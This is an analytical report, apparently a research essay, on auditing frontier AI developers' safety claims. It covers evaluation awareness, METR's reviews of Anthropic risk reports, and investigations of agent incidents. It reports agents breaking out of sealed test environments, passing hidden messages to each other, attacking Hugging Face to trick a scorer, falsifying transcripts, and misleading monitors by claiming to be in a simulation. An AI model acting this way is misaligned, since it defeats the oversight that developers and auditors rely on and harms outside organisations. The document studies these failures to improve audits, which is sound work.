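An auditor who counts only spoken suspicions of being tested can underestimate how often a model breaks rules when it doesn't notice a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 test runs and mentions being tested in 500 of them. If it never breaks the rule when it notices a test, all 20 violations happened in the other 500 runs, so its violation rate when it doesn't notice is 4%, compared with 2% overall. If it also noticed silently in another 400 runs, the 20 violations came from only 100 runs, and that rate is 20%.

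Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, however. In the study of six models, the models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though its results didn't match their actual rates.

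*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a line added to its task said it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

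Auditors can also measure how realistic a test is. For its coding simulation, OpenAI showed an AI judge pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference. But even when the judge mistakes a simulation for a real run, the model under test might still recognize it as a simulation.

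### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access because they must see and change what happens inside a model to detect evaluation awareness or correct for it. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have noticed a test, so it argues that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and affects every black-box result.

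The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, although the editing might also affect the model in other ways.

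These experiments required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, but not to read its activations. Activations matter because a model may be aware that it is being tested without writing so. To look for this awareness, researchers can build a probe by recording a model's activations on prompts that are obviously tests and prompts that are obviously real, then finding a pattern that separates the two. They then check for that pattern in new runs. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which used probes and a tool that turns activations into words. Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. In later work with a similar tool, a natural language autoencoder, it found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time.

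Researchers can also suppress the pattern and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants developers that can do this to give outside evaluators a version of the model with the pattern suppressed.

It is much less clear whether these methods are accurate enough for an audit. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe flags 80% of the runs in which a model is aware and 5% of the runs in which it isn't. If the probe flagged 6.5% of all runs, the model would have been aware in only 2% of them, and three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Real error rates are hard to establish because nobody has an independent record of what a model silently recognised. A tool that puts activations into words may also produce plausible but false sentences. Suppressing a pattern linked to awareness could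 disturb other parts of the model, so an increase in misbehaviour doesn't prove that awareness had been preventing it. Researchers can check this by suppressing unrelated patterns of the same strength and comparing the results.

OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, but in Astra's system card it acknowledges "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will preserve confidence in its ability to monitor models. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no promising backup.

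Apollo therefore makes a stronger case for the weakness of black-box tests than for the strength of the replacement. It also doesn't discuss another remedy, comparing tests with records of real use, as OpenAI did with its six models. This comparison requires access to the developer's usage logs rather than to the model's internals. It can show that a test is misleading but not why, and it cannot be done for a model that nobody has used yet.

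An auditor could test how reliable white-box methods are by trying them on models with deliberately planted behaviors. The developer would train several copies of a model, give some of them a hidden tendency to perform below their ability in tests, and not tell the auditor which. If the auditor's probes identified nine of ten altered copies and wrongly flagged one of ten normal ones, readers would have error rates to apply to the real audit. Those rates might not carry over, however, because a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.

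## What have outside reviews added to developers' own risk assessments?

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates how much danger its models pose and gives its reasons. Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of these reports or sections of them.

The first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning a model's acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting its successors' training data. It concluded that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. The report was practice for ones that Anthropic's safety policy might later require, and it came out with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

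METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came in May and covered the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research, including AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came in November and covered the same danger for the models Anthropic had by 15 July.

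| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public material | Full risk report, internal review, test data, written answers, interviews | Full risk report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal review, monitoring results | Private risk report and extensive other data |
| What METR accepted | Sabotage risk is very low | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Risk from automated research is very low | Risk from automated research is low |
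| What METR disputed | That a model would need to write out its reasoning to hide bad motives | That Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests | That the report's evidence was enough to support its conclusion | Whether the models were still below an early-warning threshold |
| Redactions | Justified | Appropriate, though part of one passage could be public | None to assess | METR described all those important to its conclusions |
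| Anthropic's response | Revised its account of how training affected the models' reasoning | Revised the report, after which METR dropped two significant and six minor issues | METR expected it to correct a miscounted survey answer | Planned its own report on the pace of its progress |

METR also published a lighter review in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument about models that might pursue goals the company did not intend. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report.

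Anthropic also had an instance of its own model Mythos 5 review the same section, and gave it more records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and produced its review in 24 minutes. It found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but a person who had read only the risk report would probably have had little chance of finding those failures.

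### Mistakes in the developer's account

In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its review depended on. One was that the company had not directly trained its models to make their chain of thought look better, for example by penalising them for writing about deception. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

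The correction mattered because such training can teach a model to leave bad motives out of its chain of thought. METR thought Anthropic's report was too confident on this point even after the revision, because hiding a motive might be easy enough for a model to do without written planning.

Anthropic discovered that its own answer was wrong after METR asked a specific question. METR had not found the mistake in the company's records. An auditor with modest access can evidently be useful if it knows what to ask, but it depends on the company to look properly and report what it finds. METR tried to reduce that dependence by interviewing employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more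 computing power had gone into the newer model.

Another error emerged only after METR saw more of the records. Anthropic based its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The company reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, but three had at first thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible. In March, METR objected that the company's report overstated the result, and wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and more detail about the follow-ups. It also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which meant that METR had repeated the company's miscount in its March objection.

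The miscount affected one answer in 16. A worse problem was that the lowest answer on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. The questions also referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1%.

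Private answers sometimes eased one of METR's concerns while raising another. In early 2026, Anthropic told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check of the missing 4% found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

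### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

METR's sharpest criticism came in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically even while people still chose the research direction.

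METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a dangerous field of research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. Public use had also reassured METR in March.

Nobody has evidence from public use for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of tests the company runs before a release. A reviewer of such a model has little evidence beyond the developer's records and whatever tests the developer allows, so refusing access would damage that review much more than a review of a model already in public use.

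METR's tests also left it uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR warned that the two numbers are not a fair comparison, because it had used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating. But it had seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it thought there might be more.

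Timing limited what the reviews could achieve. In the earlier calculation, an audit was valuable because it caught a flawed model before release. The public was already using Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 when METR published its reviews of them, so the reviews could prompt repairs or influence later decisions but not delay a release. In November, METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of danger. It published this 113 days after 15 July, slightly longer than the usual gap between major model releases that Gomez and colleagues cite.

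### How much the public could check

Anthropic made only small redactions to its 2025 report, and METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the public version. In March 2026, METR examined five redacted passages and agreed that publishing them would harm the company somewhat and give the public little information. METR had minor objections to the reasons given for the redactions. For example, Anthropic had attributed one to public safety, and METR thought operational security was also a reason. The review gave readers some assurance because an outsider had compared the public and unredacted versions.

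The redactions in November were much more extensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the review that month was part of a larger project, in which Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and METR interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot see it. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

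Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR.

He may well be right. A developer that shows its auditor a lot and the public very little can still deserve trust, as the invented company Rowan did, but Rowan's auditor could trace nearly every claim to clear records. Much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A second independent opinion would be especially valuable there, but only a regulator or another auditor with the full version could give one.

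Anthropic's own August estimate was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figure doesn't directly contradict this, because it covers improvement from every cause, including any increase in computing power. The redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates, which may leave readers unsure how it separated AI's contribution from the rest.

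### One report on four companies

METR also ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. According to METR's description of the process, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could use publicly.

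According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which AI systems run without authorisation, but could not make it very robust. The assessment excluded indirect ways AI might undermine human control.

Because the companies controlled the evidence, the public report may be more favorable to them than the private ones were. METR reduced this problem by stating that, except where noted, no important conclusion relied on further redacted information. An unflattering fact could still be left out without readers knowing if no important conclusion depended on it. The report also could not provide information about developers that did not join the pilot.

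METR relied partly on the companies' own alignment assessments, which test whether a model has bad goals. Redwood Research has criticised METR for this, arguing that such assessments are less dependable than developers claim. Models probably recognise many of the tests, and they might fail to show their abilities, deliberately or not. Redwood thinks METR broadly shared the companies' view, though with less certainty. If Redwood is right, private access to the assessments would not have corrected METR's mistake, because the tests themselves were flawed.

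### Testing models and safeguards directly

Outsiders can learn some things from a model without seeing any of the developer's records. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's finding about how much GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning doesn't depend on how OpenAI ran or recorded its own tests.

Outside testers can observe a model's behaviour, but they may need information from the developer to establish its cause. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research, especially in the Institute's tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR first objected that the drop meant little unless someone investigated the reason, but withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately.

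Outsiders are easier to credit with a discovery when they attack a developer's safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026. At Anthropic, a METR employee attacked some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found a number of others. A company can fix the vulnerabilities it learns about, which probably helps more than rewording an argument about risk, but someone still has to check that the fixes work.

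METR has also advised a developer on the design of its tests. In October 2025, it published its recommendations for OpenAI's dangerous-capability experiments on gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Such advice is particularly useful before the release of models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss, because the developer can't recall copies people have downloaded.

### A failure that Anthropic disclosed itself

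An embarrassing failure in Anthropic's biological safeguards became public through the company's own *Risk Report* (August 2026) rather than through an outside review. Anthropic uses automatic classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

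A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no list of suspicious requests to review.

The Next Web's account does not identify who noticed the gap. An outsider's tip to Anthropic in April 2026 concerned a second incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without biological classifiers that could block requests.

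The gap on the contractor platforms existed when Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research but not its two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A review of those sections might also have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk, and a reviewer who checked only the report's claims would have had no reason to ask about them. An auditor who requested the platforms' classifier logs could have found the gap, but only by treating an empty log as a warning. A more reliable method would have been to send a harmless imitation of a forbidden request through every route by which people could reach a model. The auditor would need a complete list of those routes, but not the model's weights.

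Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring only if the search rarely missed dangerous conversations. An outside auditor could check this by planting known examples in the data.

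Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. It disclosed an awkward failure and corrected its published rating without an audit report forcing it to. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, had gained the power to demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not used it when the August report came out.

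One such disclosure suggests that not everything the public learns about developers' mistakes comes from audits, though we can't infer from it how many failures other developers have kept private or never noticed.

### No comparison group

The published reviews are a poor sample, so readers cannot use them to estimate how outside reviewers would judge a typical developer. A developer that expects an unfavourable review can decline to invite one. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026, although vetoing either of the first two might have attracted attention because Anthropic had allowed METR to tell people that the review was under way.

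Counting corrections is not much better, because a developer can remove an issue by changing a sentence. METR's initial list for the 2025 report had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while its final list had three and nine. METR (2026) published reviews of both the earlier and later versions of the Opus 4.6 report so that readers could see which problems had gone away. One of METR's minor complaints in May was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements its survey asked about. Restoring the word makes the report more accurate but does not make the model less dangerous.

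Some recommendations from outside reviews might reduce risk. In March, METR urged Anthropic to monitor nearly all of its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of about 10%. In 2025, METR had recommended less training pressure on models' reasoning, and it was encouraged when Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. To measure how much either recommendation helped, researchers would need to know what Anthropic did, whether it would have done the same without METR, and how often the change prevented harm.

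The error that Anthropic later corrected in its February report was in a part that METR had not reviewed. But the company's assessment also changed in a part that METR had reviewed. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating for misalignment for Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to low, which it attributed to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The August rating covered newer models, so the change does not show that METR was wrong.

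A proper comparison would randomly assign outside reviewers to some sections of risk reports but not others. Suppose 30% of unreviewed sections contained a serious error and review cut this to 15%. The trial would need about 120 sections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to search both groups equally hard for remaining errors, or the reviewed sections could look worse because someone had examined them more closely.

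## What happens when the records are open but too large, incomplete or alterable?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it worked mainly from the company's written arguments and answers to questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outside investigators raw records instead, including the actions and chains of thought of more than a thousand AI agents. The investigators had far more material than they could read, and some of what they needed was missing.

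### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

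Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

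OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Better records could have prevented the breach only if someone had read them in time.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

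On a second visit, the investigators tested whether these transcripts covered enough of the attack. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back to study a much larger set.

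OpenAI chose the larger set with a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators could now work out which agents had organised which projects. They also found false entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the ones they found were small, obvious experiments, but they showed that AI systems may alter evidence of their own actions. A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have missed this even if it described each transcript accurately.

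The investigators then repeated their test of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a particular agent, which left one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't rule out a gap of about 5%, and it doesn't cover messages that agents sent by other routes. Many transcripts were also missing part of an agent's work, so the investigators put their coverage of activity on the board at a bit over 90%. Even so, a tested estimate of what is missing is much more useful than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant.

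Wijk and colleagues could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not search it themselves. They also could not query the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This mattered because a transcript shows only what a model did in one run. In a separate incident at Anthropic, an internal model stopped an attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Investigators who had only the transcript would have thought the model was more cautious than it was.

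The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and anything after 13 July, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

METR published a proposal for fuller investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder reported, investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. In a second part, investigators would look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's fixes addressed it. METR acknowledged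 that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was one of these narrower ones, and it explains fairly well what the agents did, but not why training produced models that would do it.

### Letting AI agents read the records

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 108 years to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

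Deeper access makes this problem worse because it gives auditors more records to review. When Anthropic later agreed to give METR employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs warned in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that this would also mean "employee-level volume".

*Clio*, an Anthropic paper about a system that finds patterns in how people use the company's models, had argued similarly for AI-assisted reading because people could not read millions of messages a day. A few misread conversations will hardly change a broad pattern, but an investigator may need to find a single transcript.

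The AI readers at OpenAI were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers' accounts also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to check, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

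GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Using another developer's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential records leave its systems or bring the other model into them.

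AI assistance also left people with a lot to read. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of the searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

Checking the AI readers by hand is slow too. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about a month of full-time work to read a single transcript of three million tokens. A faster check is to make the AI reader link each claim to a passage, then have a person read a random sample of those passages. This would catch many invented claims but not anything the AI reader left out.

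An AI reader can also be misled by the records. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on an attack by Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept claiming in its chain of thought that the environment was a simulation. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the case of the internal model that stopped its attack, however, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. An auditor would therefore do better to run the AI reader both with and without the chain of thought, and to examine anything flagged in either run.

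### Anthropic's search for similar incidents

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic had identified three incidents across six runs. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular had left the connection open. Claude broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete its exercises. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

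In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed some transcripts. It had relied on AI agents because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from training, security research and many other kinds of test. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or greater severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could search on this scale.

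It is debatable whether the fourth incident counts as a success for outside review. Anthropic found it before METR had begun its review, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described as planned on 31 August. Anthropic was also studying the incidents in depth, so it might have found the missing transcripts anyway.

But preparing for the review led Anthropic to them, and the breadth of the planned review probably mattered. In July, Anthropic had said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. If METR had wanted only the three known cases, Anthropic would have had less reason to assemble the rest. The discovery is best counted as a benefit of expecting a thorough audit, as when the developer in the earlier calculation fixed half its flaws before the auditor arrived. It doesn't show how much METR could find. OpenAI's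 disclosure probably contributed more to the search as a whole, because it prompted Anthropic to start looking.

METR's own findings might add much more, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, but METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its publications by 23 November.

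Anthropic had the right transcripts but still changed its interpretation of them. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had restarted the models with altered evidence and studied their activations. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

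### Random samples and targeted searches

Financial auditors often check a sample of transactions because nobody can check them all. This works well for common errors but very badly for rare ones. Suppose exactly four of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts matter, and an auditor reads n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/481,000,000)^4

| Transcripts in the sample | Chance of finding at least one of the four | Chance of finding all four |
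|---|---|---|
| 141,000 | 0.12% | Almost zero |
| 9.2 million | 7.4% | Almost zero |
| 48.1 million | 34% | 0.01% |
| 254 million | 95% | 8% |
| 475 million | Over 99.9% | 95% |

An auditor would need to read more than half of the collection to have a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. If each run counts as one transcript, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 141,000 transcripts rises to 0.2%. For a 95% chance, an auditor would need to read about 167 million, which is still too many to be practical for people.

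Anthropic first searched test runs in which internet access seemed possible, rather than a random sample. This search covered six of the seven relevant runs. About one in 23,500 of the searched runs was relevant, compared with one in 69 million in the whole collection, so relevant runs were almost 3,000 times as common in the targeted set.

A targeted search depends on investigators guessing correctly what to look for. The first stage of Anthropic's larger search set aside about 98% of the transcripts because they contained no sign of internet access. That filter makes sense for finding attacks on outside organisations, but it would be a poor way to find a model that had quietly damaged files inside the company.

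A targeted review still needs an accurate reader. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to sort through. Raising the threshold for flagging a transcript would reduce that number but could also mean missing a real incident.

### Estimating what a search misses

The larger search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown ones.

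Reading some of the discarded transcripts would not help much. If an auditor read 3,000 of the 472 million that the first stage set aside and found no incidents, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the 472 million contained one. That could still be about 472,000 transcripts.

Planting test cases is a better way to estimate how many incidents a search misses. The auditor writes realistic transcripts that contain incidents, hides them among the real ones and keeps the list secret. The developer runs its search as usual, and the auditor counts how many planted cases the search flags. If it finds 45 out of 60, its estimated detection rate is 75%. If it also finds three real incidents, the estimated total is 3 / 0.75, or four, so one is probably missing. But with so few real incidents, the true number could easily be three or six. If the search finds all 60 planted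 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search misses no more than about 5% of cases like them.

The planted cases have to go everywhere the developer stores transcripts, not only into the set it has chosen to search. If cases had been planted only in the set Anthropic searched in July, the search could have found all of them and still overlooked the missing set. The cases also need to be as hard to recognise as real incidents. A transcript in which a model openly announces an attack would be a poor test of a monitor that classified Mythos 5's claims about being in a simulation as true. Planted cases can't show how often a search misses a kind of incident the auditor hasn't imagined.

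### Keeping the records

An auditor can search only what the developer has kept. The January incident came to light in August, so deleting transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. Anthropic generally stores transcripts from its benchmark tests, which helped make the later search possible.

A good retention rule would cover more than the transcripts. In the invented intrusion test, the developer would number each of the 500 runs before it started, including any that later failed. It would keep the transcripts, settings, scores and checkpoint for a fixed period, along with a note explaining any deletion. An automatic check would alert staff if the number of transcripts saved differed from the number of runs started.

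Such a check matters because missing records can easily go unnoticed. During a software migration in February 2026, a wrong setting caused some of OpenAI's audit logs for business customers to disappear. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. OpenAI found out when customers complained. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar gap in their logs.

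A retention rule can't prove that the developer registered every run or that its records were accurate to begin with. It can also conflict with privacy, since some customers don't want an AI company to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic product for businesses that combines automatic monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. Zero retention protects customers' secrets, but an auditor who later doubted the monitor could not read the conversations to check it. Privacy is a much weaker reason to delete records of tests that a developer runs on its own models.

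### Fixing the rules before the results

A developer can use a hash to prove that it has not changed a document. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string.

Before the intrusion test, the developer would write down the tasks, the number of attempts, the 50% threshold and the rule for counting refusals and tool failures. It would add random characters to this document so that nobody could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. It would then calculate the hash and send it to the auditor, who could not learn the tasks from it. After the test, the developer would hand over the document and the auditor would recalculate the hash. If the two hashes matched, the developer could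 not have seen the results and then switched from a counting rule that gave 50% to one that gave 30%.

The hash does not show that the rule was sensible, or that the developer hadn't already run the test in secret and written the rule to suit the result. A dishonest developer could also send hashes of several plans and later reveal only the most convenient one. The auditor should therefore insist on seeing every plan for which it received a hash, and compare the dates with records of when the company's computers ran the model.

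### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Hashes can also protect transcripts, in the kind of tamper-evident log that AAL-4 calls for. Such a log is append-only, meaning a system can add entries but not change or delete old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing entry 200 would change its hash and the hash of every later entry. If the auditor regularly receives a copy of the latest hash, even a senior engineer at the company cannot change earlier entries without causing a mismatch.

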